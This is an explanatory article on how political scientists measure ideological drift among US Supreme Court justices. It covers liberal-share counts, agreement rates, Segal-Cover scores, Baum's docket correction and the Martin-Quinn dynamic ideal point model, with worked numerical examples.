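# Measuring Ideological Drift of Judges over Their Tenure

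## What it means for a judge to drift

Ideological drift is a lasting change in a judge's position, measured on a scale that researchers try to keep fixed. Most research on it concerns the Supreme Court of the United States, whose justices often serve for decades and leave a public record of their votes. A justice who joins that Court as a conservative and leaves twenty-five years later among its liberals may have drifted, or may have kept the same views while the Court, its cases or the law changed. Counting votes is not enough to measure drift, because the voting record can look much the same in either case.

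### The Court and its votes

Nine justices sit on the Supreme Court. The president nominates each justice, the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee, and confirmed justices hold the post for life. Nearly all the Court's cases come from lower courts, and the justices choose which ones to hear from a much larger number of petitions. The cases they hear in a given period make up the docket. In each case, a justice essentially votes to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The ruling binds every other court in the country, and only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, as a senator noted in the Congressional Record. The Court's working year, called a term, begins in October and is named for the year it begins, so a vote from March 2006 belongs to the 2005 term.

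Whether a vote to affirm or reverse is liberal or conservative depends on who won in the lower court. A vote to reverse helps a prisoner who lost there and hurts a prisoner who won. The Supreme Court Database, built by the political scientist Harold Spaeth, therefore marks votes as liberal or conservative according to who benefits. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) sets out the rules. A conservative vote goes against the defendant in a criminal case, against women or minorities in a civil-rights case, and against the individual in a dispute with the government over free speech, privacy or due process. In labour cases, it goes against a union in a dispute with an individual, or against an individual in a dispute with a business. In cases on economic regulation, it favours the business over the government. A liberal vote favours the opposite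 side in each of these cases.

These rules separate justices who are widely regarded as different. William Rehnquist, whom newspapers described as a conservative when Richard Nixon nominated him in 1971, sided with defendants in about 20% of criminal cases and with civil-rights plaintiffs in 27% of 694 discrimination cases. William Brennan, a liberal by reputation, voted against such parties only about a fifth of the time. But much of the trouble in this field arises because the coding records who gained from a vote but not how much the winning side had asked for. A vote against a modest claim therefore counts the same as a vote against an outlandish one.

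A researcher can use many coded votes to estimate a judge's ideal point, a number that places the judge on a left-right line so as to account for those votes. Higher numbers mean more conservative. The ideal point describes the judge's revealed position, meaning the position the votes imply, which can differ from what the judge privately believes. Ruger (2005), in *Justice Harry Blackmun and the Phenomenon of Judicial Preference Change*, points to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case in which the Court struck down a state law against gay sex. Thomas disliked the law as policy but voted to uphold it because he found nothing in the Constitution against it. His vote counts as conservative, and an ideal point estimated only from votes does not reflect his dislike of the law.

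A change in a judge's revealed position may mean that the judge wants different outcomes, or that the judge wants the same outcomes but now reads the Constitution differently. Ruger calls his subject "preference change" but concedes in a footnote that "jurisprudence change" would often serve equally well. The distinction matters when a judge claims to have kept the same principles, because votes show principles only indirectly.

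### The assumption of stability

Most people who wrote about the Court long assumed that justices do not drift. President George W. Bush expressed this assumption bluntly in October 2005, the day after he nominated his White House counsel, Harriet Miers. He told reporters that "20 years from now she'll be the same person with the same philosophy", and that he had no doubt the same was true of John Roberts, his choice for Chief Justice (The White House, *President Holds Press Conference*, 2005). He was responding to conservatives' complaints about past Republican appointees. The Dallas Morning News (2005) reported that conservatives were particularly critical of Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, all of whom had backed abortion rights. Bush's own father had nominated Souter. The prediction about Miers could not be tested, because Bush accepted her withdrawal just over three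 weeks later (*Statement Announcing the Withdrawal of the Nomination of Harriet E. Miers*, 2005).

Two months before the promise, David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had made a more careful case for the same view in the *Chicago Tribune*. To some people's expectation that Roberts would grow more moderate on the bench, he replied, "Don't believe it" (quoted by Epstein and colleagues). The blog post *Souter?* (2005) summarises his reasons. He argued that presidents almost never misjudge their nominees on the issues they cared about at the time, and that the surprises come on new issues nobody had thought to ask about. He also argued that Souter and John Paul Stevens looked liberal because American politics had shifted to the right around them. Strauss was comparing them with the liberals of an earlier Court, while most commentators compared them with their colleagues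 in 2005. By then, neither had joined the earlier liberal justices who held capital punishment unconstitutional in all circumstances, or adopted the view of four justices in 1973 that states may not fund schools from local property taxes when rich districts end up spending far more per pupil.

The assumption is consistent with common sense, since justices arrive in middle age or later, after careers spent arguing about law. Of the thirty-six appointed between 1937 and the mid-2000s, twenty were judges or law professors when nominated. Some data also support the assumption. Epstein and colleagues compared newspaper editorials' descriptions of each nominee's ideology before confirmation with the share of the nominee's later votes as a justice that were conservative. The correlation over the 1953 to 2005 terms was 0.797, which is very high for a forecast made from editorials.

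A single percentage for a whole career is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because it averages the early years with the late ones. A justice who voted conservatively 70% of the time for ten terms and 30% of the time for the next ten, on dockets of equal size, would average 50% and look like a lifelong moderate. Only a term-by-term record can show movement, and when Epstein and colleagues built one, they concluded that most long-serving justices had moved.

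### Why it mattered who was right

Drift matters in practice to the presidents who appoint justices. Nixon said that a president's most important appointments are those to the Supreme Court, and his own record supports this, since his appointee William Rehnquist stayed on the Court for three decades after Nixon left office in 1974. The law professors Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson use the term "partisan entrenchment" for the way a party that holds the White House, with a cooperative Senate, can extend its views into the courts for the roughly eighteen years that an average justice serves. Entrenchment works only if justices keep those views. If appointees commonly drift away from them within a decade, a president might do better to choose for legal distinction or to please some group of voters.

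Senators reason in the same way about life tenure. Since 1789, Epstein and colleagues note, the Senate has rejected only nine nominees for cabinet posts but about one in five candidates for the Court. They cite an estimate that a very liberal senator has less than a 10% chance of voting for a moderately qualified, extremely conservative nominee, against close to 90% for a very conservative senator. Such a fight makes sense if the vote settles what the country will get for decades. It makes less sense if the nominee's later views are anyone's guess. Several civil-rights groups testified against Souter in 1990. In the 2004 term he sided with the civil-rights claimant in ten cases out of twelve, nearly as often as Stevens, who did so in eleven. (Twelve cases are few, but nobody would mistake that for the record of an enemy.)

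Whether justices drift matters to lawyers deciding whether to bring a case. If justices' views never change, attacking a precedent makes little sense until one of its supporters retires, but if they do change, an argument that lost by one vote ten years ago may be worth trying again before the same nine people. Epstein and colleagues think drift decided the outcome of *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), in which O'Connor cast the fifth vote to uphold the University of Michigan law school's use of race in admissions. By their estimate, she probably would not have done so if she had kept the views she started with.

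### Four things that look like drift

A justice's record may look more liberal than it did fifteen years earlier because the justice changed, which is drift. The record can also look more liberal because the cases, the justice's colleagues, or settled law changed, and the justice has not drifted in any of those situations.

A change in the justice is the easiest kind to picture. In 2000, an imaginary Justice Hale votes to uphold a warrantless police search of a parked car. In 2015, she votes to throw out the evidence in a case with the same facts and the same precedents. If she continues to vote that way, her position has moved. Such closely matched cases almost never occur in practice, because the Court has little reason to take up a question it has already answered.

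Epstein and colleagues invent a "Justice B" to show how a change in the cases can look like a change in the judge. She thinks the police may search a home only with a warrant. In her first term, the Court hears ten search cases, nine of them without a warrant, and she votes for the defendant in nine. In her second term, nine of the ten searches had a warrant, and she votes for the defendant in one. Her support for defendants has fallen from 90% to 10%, although she has applied the same rule throughout. The example is deliberately extreme, but milder versions should be common, because the justices choose their cases and need not choose the same mix every year.

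Many descriptions of a justice are really comparisons with her colleagues. A justice might stand exactly in the middle of the Court, with four colleagues to her left and four to her right. If the four on her left retire over fifteen years and presidents replace them with people to her right, she becomes the Court's most liberal member without changing a single view. *Janus of Jurisprudence* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2007) reports a similar argument about Stevens by Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago. Sunstein argued that Stevens was at the Court's centre in 1980 and "hasn't much changed" since, while the left wing around him vanished. Turnover on this scale is normal over a long career. Greenhouse's *Change and Continuity on the Supreme Court* reports that Byron White saw thirteen new colleagues arrive in thirty-one years. The eleven years without a new justice that ended in 2005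 were the longest such stretch since the 1820s.

Settled law is the hardest of the four to see in a voting record. Primus (2017), in *Senator Flake isn't a Liberal, and Neither is Chief Justice Roberts*, illustrates it with firearms. Suppose a justice votes that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to own guns, and later votes that it does not give them a right to carry automatic weapons near schools. The first vote counts as conservative and the second as liberal. The justice also appears to have changed sides, voting with the Court's conservatives in the first case and its liberals in the second. Yet plenty of people hold both opinions at once. Between the two votes, the Court settled the first question and lawyers moved on to the next one. Respect for precedent can produce a similar effect. A justice who dissented when the Court created a right may later vote to apply it because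 it is now the law.

Primus thinks most of the apparent leftward movement of Republican appointees comes from a rightward shift in the questions at the edge of the law. Republican appointees have held the majority almost continuously since 1970, and the law has moved right on most subjects, with gay rights as his main exception. As the questions move right too, a conservative who does not accept every new argument starts to cast liberal votes. Samuel Alito, appointed by the same president as Roberts, did not seem to move left as Roberts did. Primus's explanation is that Alito began further to the right, and the questions had not yet moved far enough to reach his position.

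That reply is coherent, but it makes the argument hard to test. If shifts in the questions can explain both a justice who seems to move and one who does not, votes alone cannot confirm the argument, and testing it requires separate evidence of where the questions stood. Primus was disputing a news story and acknowledged that he had not read the underlying studies closely. He also accepted that some drift is real, agreeing that Harry Blackmun moved left on the death penalty and finding it plausible that Kennedy did on affirmative action.

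These four factors also affect one another. New colleagues change which cases the Court accepts and which precedents it sets, and those precedents shape the cases that lawyers bring next. A researcher who corrects for one factor still has to account for the others.

### Balkin's "ideological drift"

"Ideological drift" also has an older meaning. Jack Balkin coined the term in 1990 to describe how an idea or policy changes its political meaning as people use it in new settings. An idea can drift in this sense even if no judge changes position. In 2007 Balkin pointed out that Epstein and colleagues were using his term for something else, justices who move left or right, and they agreed.

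*Testimony of David Strauss* (2005), given to the Senate committee considering Roberts's nomination, describes a change in what "judicial conservative" means. In 1971, Strauss said, the label meant a judge who deferred to elected legislatures and followed precedent. By 2005 it meant one who distrusted Congress and was eager to overturn precedent, which is close to the opposite. Conservative views on free speech for advertisers shifted in a similar way. When the Court first gave commercial advertising some constitutional protection in 1976, Rehnquist dissented because he wanted to leave the matter to legislatures. A generation later, Thomas was among the strongest advocates of extending that protection.

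Balkin's subject differs from the movement of judges, but it affects the measurement of that movement in one way. A vote for someone making a free-speech claim against the government ordinarily counts as liberal, while a vote for a business resisting regulation counts as conservative. A company that challenges a ban on its advertisements fits both descriptions. Whoever classifies the vote has to decide which rule applies, and any comparison of a justice's votes in 1976 with votes in 2001 depends on that decision.

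## Counting votes and agreements

Once researchers have marked each vote as liberal or conservative, they can start looking for drift by plotting a justice's share of liberal votes term by term. If they distrust those labels, they can instead count how often the justice agrees with a colleague. For a fixed starting point, they can compare the votes with expectations published in newspapers before the justice's confirmation. These counts take little work and anyone can check them, but a change in the mix of cases can distort all of them.

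### The share of liberal votes

A justice's liberal share for a term is the number of liberal votes divided by all the votes the justice cast that term. In *Do Sincere Political Preferences Change?*, the conference draft of a study published three years later, Epstein, Hoekstra and colleagues (1995) calculated this share for civil liberties cases, which the Court hears in good numbers every term. Their category covers criminal procedure, civil rights, the First Amendment, due process, privacy and disputes about lawyers. By their count, Byron White's liberal share fell from 60.8% in the 1962 term to 26.3% in the 1986 term. Hugo Black's rose from 50% in 1937 to 94.2% in 1956, then fell to 55.6% by 1970.

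Having the whole series of terms helps distinguish a settling-in period from a longer trend. The political scientist Timothy Hagle compared justices' first two terms with the rest of their careers and concluded that nine of thirteen, including White, had gone through a period of settling in. Epstein and colleagues found no such period for White, because his first two terms were the start of a long decline.

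A justice's share of liberal votes in a single term is noisy, though. White's share jumped from 35.1% in 1976 to 53.3% in 1977, which is unlikely to reflect an equally large change in his views. If a justice decides fifty cases and has an even chance of voting liberal in each, the standard error of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so a move from 43% one year to 57% the next could easily be due to chance.

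Using more terms will average out the noise, but it won't remove the main assumption that a liberal vote is equally easy to cast in every term.

### Agreement with a colleague

An agreement rate is the number of cases in which two justices voted for the same side, divided by the number in which both took part. Ruger uses it to show that Harry Blackmun moved away from Chief Justice Warren Burger, agreeing with him 90% of the time in Blackmun's first term and less than 60% by 1981. The method doesn't require deciding which side is liberal, so it also works for cases that are hard to label, such as a company defending its advertisements.

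A falling agreement rate shows that two justices have moved apart, but not which of them moved. Comparing both with several colleagues helps. If the other justices still agree with one another at the old rates, the justice whose rates have all changed is more likely to have moved.

Unanimous cases also distort the rate. If two justices agree in half of all contested cases and 40% of cases are unanimous, they agree 70% of the time overall. If unanimous cases rise to 60% of the docket, their agreement rises to 80% although neither has changed. An analyst can avoid this by counting only closely divided cases, as the political scientist Joseph Kobylka did for Blackmun and Burger. But the mix of cases still affects the rate, because two justices with fixed views disagree only when a case falls between their positions, and a term full of such cases will make them look like opponents.

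### A baseline from before appointment

The newspaper editorials that predicted justices' votes so well are the raw material of the Segal-Cover score, which Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover introduced in 1989. Researchers collect editorials from two liberal and two conservative newspapers, published between the nomination and the Senate's vote, and code how the editors describe the nominee's ideology. The score runs from 0 for a nominee whom the editors unanimously call conservative to 1 for one whom they unanimously call liberal. (Higher means more liberal here, the reverse of an ideal point. The original version ran from −1 to +1.)

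The score is useful because it is not based on the judge's votes. As Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) point out in *Measuring Political Preferences*, a researcher who calls a judge conservative because she votes conservatively has learned only that her votes predict her votes. To measure drift, an analyst can use the score as a baseline, calculating what share of a justice's votes it predicts will be liberal and checking whether the justice departs from that share over time.

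A departure could also arise because the editors misjudged the nominee. Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, extended the scores back to nominees of Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. Their model badly underestimated the liberalism of William O. Douglas, who scored 0.46 on the older scale. Douglas cast 45% of his civil liberties votes for the liberal side in the 1940 term and 98.3% in the 1963 term, so the editors may have described the nominee of 1939 accurately. Their score could not reflect his later votes because it stays the same for a whole career.

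The score also works better for some areas of law than others. Editors tend to write about a nominee's views on civil rights and say little about tax law or patents, so a gap between a justice's score and her tax votes is poor evidence that her ideology changed. Epstein and Mershon, in *Measuring political preferences*, warn that analysts often use such measures beyond their original purpose without checking that they are still valid.

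### Correcting for the cases

Suppose a justice hears 60 civil liberties cases in each of two terms. She takes the liberal side in 80% of discrimination cases and 20% of criminal cases, and her views never change. In the first term the Court hears 40 discrimination cases and 20 criminal ones, so she casts 32 + 4 = 36 liberal votes, or 60%. In the second it hears 25 discrimination cases and 35 criminal ones, so she casts 20 + 7 = 27, or 45%. Her liberal share drops 15 points only because the mix of cases changed.

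An analyst can catch this change by sorting the cases by subject. It is harder to catch cases becoming more difficult within a subject, for instance because lawyers who have won modest claims come back with bolder ones. *Measuring Policy Change in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Baum, 1988) adapted a correction meant to deal with changes in case content generally. If cases have become harder for the liberal side, nearly every justice's liberal share should fall, so the typical fall among justices who stayed on the Court estimates how much harder the cases became.

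The calculation compares natural courts, which are periods when the Court's membership stays the same. For each pair of neighbouring natural courts, the analyst finds the change in liberal share for every justice who sat in both. The analyst then subtracts the median of these changes from every justice's share in the later period. White's share in the 1975 term was 37.8% and the median change was −3.32 points, so his corrected share is 37.8 − (−3.32), or 41.1%.

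In this example of the correction, Justice Lund's two terms are neighbouring natural courts, and she has four continuing colleagues. Like Lund, three of them (Adler, Brandt and Moss) have fixed views, but the fourth, Price, has moved to the left. The median change is −15 points.

| Justice | First term | Second term | Raw change | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 85% | 75% | −10 | +5 |
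| Brandt | 70% | 50% | −20 | −5 |
| Lund | 60% | 45% | −15 | 0 |
| Moss | 50% | 35% | −15 | 0 |
| Price | 30% | 35% | +5 | +20 |

The correction works well for Lund and Moss, who no longer appear to have drifted, and for Price, whose drift now shows. His raw share had barely changed because the harder cases offset his movement. The correction works less well for Adler and Brandt, who appear to move five points in opposite directions. It adds the same 15 points to every judge's second-term share, but the new docket affected these two by different amounts.

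The raw shares could also match those in the table if the cases had stayed the same and a crime wave had turned Adler, Brandt, Lund and Moss against defendants. The correction would then give the same answers, but they would be wrong. Lund would have moved 15 points to the right instead of the zero the correction gives, and Price would have moved 5 points instead of 20. The analyst cannot tell from the votes which of these two explanations is true.

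Baum's defence, in later work that Epstein and colleagues quote, was that it would be "quite unlikely" for so many justices to have a change of heart at once. That is reasonable for sudden, unrelated conversions. It is less convincing when something could influence all of them together. The political scientist S. Sidney Ulmer found that Black's support for civil liberties claims fell as crime rates rose, and Black's colleagues lived through the same rise. (Two trends that move together prove little about cause, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.)

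The correction can change the conclusions considerably. Baum applied it to the 1946 to 1985 terms and concluded that the Court of the 1950s under Earl Warren was more conservative, and the later Court under Burger more liberal, than their decisions suggested, though he called the method imperfect.

### Sixteen justices

Epstein, Hoekstra and colleagues (1998) combined these tools in *Do Political Preferences Change?* to test the assumption that justices' preferences are stable. They studied all sixteen justices who served at least ten terms and whose whole careers fell between the 1937 and 1993 terms. They looked for a trend over time in each justice's corrected share of liberal civil liberties votes. Seven held steady: Brennan, Burger, Burton, Harlan, Jackson, Marshall and Stewart. The other nine changed: Black, Blackmun, Clark, Douglas, Frankfurter, Powell, Reed, Warren and White.

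In the 1995 draft, the team first checked whether the mix of subjects had changed during each career. They found a substantial change for only four justices, and only in the proportion of criminal cases. They then plotted each justice's corrected shares and fitted whatever shape seemed right. The fit for White is a straight line falling by 0.91 points a term, and the fit for Stanley Reed is one falling by 2.14. The fits for Black and Douglas are curves that rise and then fall. Choosing the shape after seeing the plot makes a significant result easier to obtain, so the borderline cases deserve some suspicion. Indeed, three of the sixteen verdicts differ between the draft and the published article. The draft counted ten justices as changing, including Harlan and Stewart but not Frankfurter.

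The draft's appendix also shows that the team misapplied Baum's correction. They subtracted only the change since the previous natural court, but a comparison across a career needs the running total of these changes. White's raw share fell 14.2 points, from 49.3% in 1974 to 35.1% in 1976. The median justice fell 3.32 points between the two natural courts, so nearly 11 points of White's fall should remain. In the draft's corrected series he falls by only half a point, because the team took 10.36 points off his 1974 figure for an earlier change but did not take the same amount off his 1976 figure.

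Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, made four objections to the published study:

- The method estimates nothing about individual cases, so nobody can know whether Baum's correction has dealt with the changing docket.
- The study treats each term's percentage as exact, although it comes from a small and varying number of cases. The standard errors are therefore wrong.
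- It assumes that a justice's position in one term is independent of the position in the term before, when some continuity is what anyone would expect.
- It lacks a complete statistical model of the votes, which makes it difficult to draw inferences from the results.

The objection about the docket is the most serious. Lee Epstein and Jeffrey Segal, who co-wrote the 1998 study, later joined Martin and Quinn in the 2007 article on drift, where they acknowledge that Baum's method assumes stable preferences throughout a career. The 1998 study therefore relied on the very assumption it was testing. The correction can still pick out a justice who moves while most colleagues stay put, but it would miss a drift that most of the Court shared. The nine are therefore best understood as justices who moved relative to their colleagues. *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, by Martin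 and Quinn, used a different model and found change in fourteen of sixteen long-serving justices.

### Staying within one area of law

Another way to handle a changing docket is to compare only similar cases and record how their facts differ. Segal (1983), in *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically*, did this with the Court's search-and-seizure decisions from 1962 to 1981, recording facts such as whether the police had a warrant, where they searched and how far they intruded. He took these facts from the lower court's opinion. Some earlier researchers had used the Supreme Court's own findings, such as whether the police had probable cause, but a justice may make such a finding to justify a decision already made.

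Segal then estimated how much each fact mattered with a probit model, a standard method for outcomes that can go only two ways. In simplified form:

P(search upheld) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × warrant + b₂ × home + …)

Each fact takes the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each b is its estimated weight. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 0.5 gives about 69%. The full model, which also allowed for changes in the Court's membership, predicted 76% of the Court's decisions correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would get at least half of them right, so the facts clearly help predict decisions, though many remain unexplained.

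To look for drift, an analyst can fit such a model to one justice's votes and add a term for time. If the chance of upholding a search with the same recorded facts falls from 69% to 50% over a career, a change in those facts cannot explain the drop. In 1986, Burton Atkins and Terry Sloope applied similar reasoning to Black. According to Epstein and colleagues, the two controlled for the kinds of cases and for the Court's overall level of support, and still found that Black's support for civil liberties declined over time.

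New precedents can change what the law requires in a search even when the recorded facts are the same. A result from one area of law also may not hold in others. In the 1995 draft, Robert Jackson's share of liberal votes fell by about 2.5 points a term across all civil liberties cases, but there was no trend without the criminal procedure cases.

The greater difficulty is the small number of votes. When Segal ran his model for individual justices, many of the estimates were not statistically significant. *A Roadblock Too Far?* examined 92 search-and-seizure decisions in which Sandra Day O'Connor took part, split into periods of 34, 32 and 26 cases. With so few cases in each period, her share of liberal votes would have to change by about 25 percentage points between the first and last periods before chance became an unlikely explanation.

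## Estimating a justice's position in each term

The Martin-Quinn model, an alternative to corrected vote counts, treats each vote separately. It uses the votes to estimate each justice's position in each term and where each case divided the Court. Political scientists widely use the estimated positions, called Martin-Quinn scores, to describe justices and as data in other studies.

### From distances to votes

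The model comes from the spatial theory of voting, in which the possible outcomes of a case are points on a left-right line. Each justice has an ideal point on the same line and prefers the outcome that lies closer to it. Let θ be the justice's ideal point in a given term, x_A the position of the policy that results if the Court affirms the lower court, and x_R the position that results if it reverses. The value of each outcome to the justice falls with the square of its distance from θ, plus a random amount for whatever else affects the vote:

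value of reversing = −(θ − x_R)² + noise

value of affirming = −(θ − x_A)² + noise

The justice votes to reverse if the first value is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other removes the θ² terms and leaves

z = (x_A² − x_R²) + 2(x_R − x_A)θ + ε

The two expressions in brackets depend only on the case, so Martin and Quinn replace them with single letters:

z = α + βθ + ε

- z is the latent utility, meaning how much more the justice values reversing than affirming. Nobody observes it. The justice votes to reverse when z is above zero and to affirm otherwise.
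- α is the case's general pull toward reversal, which is the same for every justice.
- β describes how strongly the case divides left from right. It is positive when conservatives favour reversal and negative when liberals do.
- θ is the justice's ideal point in that term.
- ε is the difference between the two noise terms. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The probability of a vote to reverse is therefore Φ(α + βθ), where Φ is the same cumulative normal curve that Segal used for search cases. A justice is equally likely to vote either way when α + βθ = 0, so the cut point is −α/β. Substituting the original expressions for α and β gives (x_A + x_R)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes.

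Suppose affirming would put the law at −0.25 and reversing would put it at 0.25. Then α = 0, β = 1 and the cut point is 0. A justice at 1.86 votes to reverse with probability Φ(1.86) = 0.97, a justice at 0 with probability 0.50, and a justice at −1 with probability 0.16. The table adds three other cases heard by the same justices.

| Case | Cut point | Justice at 1.86 | Justice at 0 | Justice at −1 |
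|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| α = −1, β = 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| α = 0, β = −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| α = 0.3, β = 0 | none | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Reversal would go further in the second case than in the first, so all three justices become less likely to support it, although none has changed position. The drop is 16 points for the justice on the right, 34 for the one in the middle and 14 for the one on the left. Baum's correction would have to apply the same figure to all three. In the last case, the votes are unrelated to ideology, so they can't be used to estimate the justices' positions.

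The third case differs from the first only in that reversal is the liberal result. Researchers do not have to code this direction themselves. The data record only whether each justice voted to reverse or affirm, and the model estimates β for each case from which justices voted together. This avoids having to label a company's free-speech claim as liberal or conservative.

Equations of this kind began in school testing as item response models, with pupils in place of justices and questions in place of cases. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* explains the connection using a simpler model, in which a pupil whose ability is 2.4 above a question's difficulty answers correctly 92% of the time. The pupil's ability corresponds to a justice's conservatism or liberalism. But test questions have right answers, so a better pupil should do better on every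 question, whereas a more conservative justice is more likely to vote to reverse in some cases and less likely in others.

The derivation also assumes that justices vote for the outcome they prefer without considering what their colleagues will do. If some votes are tactical, the estimates still describe revealed positions, but Martin and Quinn acknowledge that these positions could then change for strategic reasons.

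### Fixing the scale

Votes alone cannot determine the numbers on the line, because doubling every θ and halving every β leaves every probability unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. An analyst has to settle the units and direction some other way.

Martin and Quinn use prior distributions, which represent the values the analyst considers plausible before looking at the votes. Each case's α and β have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Most justices' positions in the unobserved term before they joined the Court also have a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For nine justices, the prior has a variance of only 0.1 and a different mean: −3 for Douglas, −2 for Marshall and Brennan, −1 for Fortas, 1 for Harlan and Frankfurter, 2 for Rehnquist, and 2.5 for Scalia and Thomas. These means make the right-hand end of the line conservative.

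The special starting values also build some of the justices' reputations into the scores. Thomas's prior range for his first term, including the movement the model allows before that term, is about 1.6 to 3.4. For a justice without a special starting value, the range is roughly −2.1 to 2.1. The votes can pull an estimate outside its prior range, but the early scores of these nine justices still reflect their starting values as well as their votes. Anyone who measures drift from a justice's first term should check whether the result depends on the starting value.

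### Letting positions move

If θ had to stay the same for a whole career, the model could not show drift. If the analyst estimated θ separately in each term, every estimate would rest on one term's votes, and the series would jump about as the raw percentages do. Martin and Quinn chose a compromise called a random walk. Before the analyst looks at a term's votes, the best guess for a justice's position is the previous term's position, give or take a random step:

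θ this term = θ last term + step, where the step has mean 0 and variance Δ

The researcher chooses the evolution variance, Δ, in advance. Setting it to zero keeps the justice's position constant across terms, and making it very large means each term's position is estimated almost independently of the previous term's. Shifts to the left and right are equally likely under the prior, so it does not favour drift in either direction.

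The variances of independent steps add, so the standard deviation of the total movement is the square root of their sum. With Δ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the expected movement is √0.1 = 0.32 in one term and √(20 × 0.1) = 1.41 over twenty terms. With Δ = 0.001, it is 0.03 in one term and 0.14 over twenty. The 2002 study's fixed-position estimates put Potter Stewart at 0.37 and William Rehnquist at 3.00, so on this scale a typical move of 1.41 over a career is substantial, while 0.14 is hardly noticeable.

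Linking the terms makes each estimate more precise, because the estimate for a term with few cases also uses information from neighbouring terms. Martin and Quinn found that their estimates were almost always more precise than those from a model that treats terms as unrelated.

The price of this smoothing is a blurred record of sudden change. Take a simplified justice whose votes in any one term, considered alone, would locate her with a standard error of 0.32. She sits at 1 for many terms, moves abruptly to 0, and stays there for many more. With Δ = 0.1, the estimate for a term gives about 45% of the weight to that term's own votes, 17% to each neighbouring term and less to terms further away. With Δ = 0.001, a term's own votes get only 5%. Leaving out chance variation in the votes, the estimates around the move are:

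| Term | True position | Estimate, Δ = 0.1 | Estimate, Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the move | 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Second before | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Last before | 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| First after | 0 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Second after | 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Third after | 0 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

At the usual setting, the estimates begin to fall before the justice changes her mind. Someone trying to link the change to an event, such as a colleague's retirement, could wrongly conclude that it began before the event. At the tighter setting, a sudden change looks like a gradual one over much of a career.

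To check whether the evidence of drift depends on the chosen variance, Martin and Quinn tried several values. Some justices still showed clear trends with Δ as low as 0.01, a tenth of the usual setting, which strengthens the evidence that they drifted. Near 0.001 the estimated trends became fairly flat, but this is not evidence that a justice did not drift, because a variance that small nearly rules out movement.

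### How the computer finds the positions

The model has two unknown numbers for each case and one for each justice in each term, and no formula gives them all at once. Martin and Quinn estimate them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values in proportion to how well they fit both the votes and the priors. The method starts with rough guesses and repeats three steps.

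The first step draws a latent utility z for each vote, given the current estimates for the justice and the case. The draw comes from a normal distribution centred on α + βθ, restricted to values that match the actual vote. In the example with α = 0 and β = 1, the justice at 1.86 should strongly favour reversal. If she votes to reverse, her z averages 1.93, close to the predicted 1.86. If she votes to affirm, z must be negative and averages −0.39. An unexpected vote therefore changes the next estimates much more than an expected one.

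The computer next estimates the case parameters, α and β. It temporarily treats the z values and the justices' positions as known, so each case becomes an ordinary regression with up to nine data points, one per justice. The slope of the line is β and its height at θ = 0 is α. The computer draws a plausible pair of values instead of keeping only the best-fitting pair, so that uncertainty about the case carries over into the estimates of the justices' positions.

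The last step draws each justice's whole path through the terms, using forward filtering and backward sampling. The forward pass starts with the first term and carries the estimate forward, updating it with each term's votes. Suppose the estimate for last term was 1.0 with a variance of 0.05. Possible movement between terms adds 0.1 to the variance, so the forecast for this term is 1.0 with a variance of 0.15. If the estimate from this term's votes alone is 0.4 with a variance of 0.1, it gets a weight of 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.6. The updated estimate is 1.0 + 0.6 × (0.4 − 1.0) = 0.64, with a variance of 0.06.

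When the forward pass reaches the justice's final term, the computer draws a position for that term and works backward. Suppose it has just drawn 0.2 for the term after the one in the example. The forecast for that later term was 0.64 with a variance of 0.16, so the draw is 0.44 below the forecast. The computer moves the centre of the earlier term's distribution by 0.06 ÷ 0.16, or 0.375, of that gap, from 0.64 to 0.475, and draws a position around that value. A sudden change therefore also shifts the estimates for the terms before it.

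The new positions feed into the next round of latent utilities. For the 2002 study, Martin and Quinn discarded the first 20,000 rounds, when the values were still settling, and ran 200,000 more, which took over six days. A justice's score for a term is the average of the justice's draws for that term. The middle 95% of the draws form a credible interval, which contains the justice's position with 95% probability if the model and its priors are right.

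### What the 2002 study found

The study covered the 47 terms from 1953 to 1999, in which 29 justices voted on 3,450 non-unanimous cases. The number of cases per term varied from 104 in 1986 to 40 in 1996. When a term has fewer cases, the votes carry less weight in a justice's score for that term, so the score depends more on neighbouring terms and on the chosen evolution variance.

Martin and Quinn first estimated one fixed position per justice. The estimates were most precise near the middle of the Court. The standard deviation was 0.05 for Stewart and 0.61 for William O. Douglas, the liberal at the far left end. Many cases divide justices near the centre, but few have a cut point far enough left to show exactly how liberal a very liberal justice is. In the example case with a cut point at 0, a justice at −3 votes to reverse about once in 700 cases and a justice at −6 practically never,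 so a few dozen votes are not enough to distinguish them.

They then let positions move, with an evolution variance of 0.1 for everyone except Douglas. They gave him 0.001 because he was so far from the centre and heard so few cases late in his career. Imai, Lo and Olmsted (2016), in *Fast Estimation of Ideal Points with Massive Data*, say this in effect fixed him at his starting value of −3. His estimate had been −6.66 when positions were held constant across terms. His flat line in the dynamic results therefore comes from the settings and is not evidence against the rise in his liberal share in the earlier vote counts.

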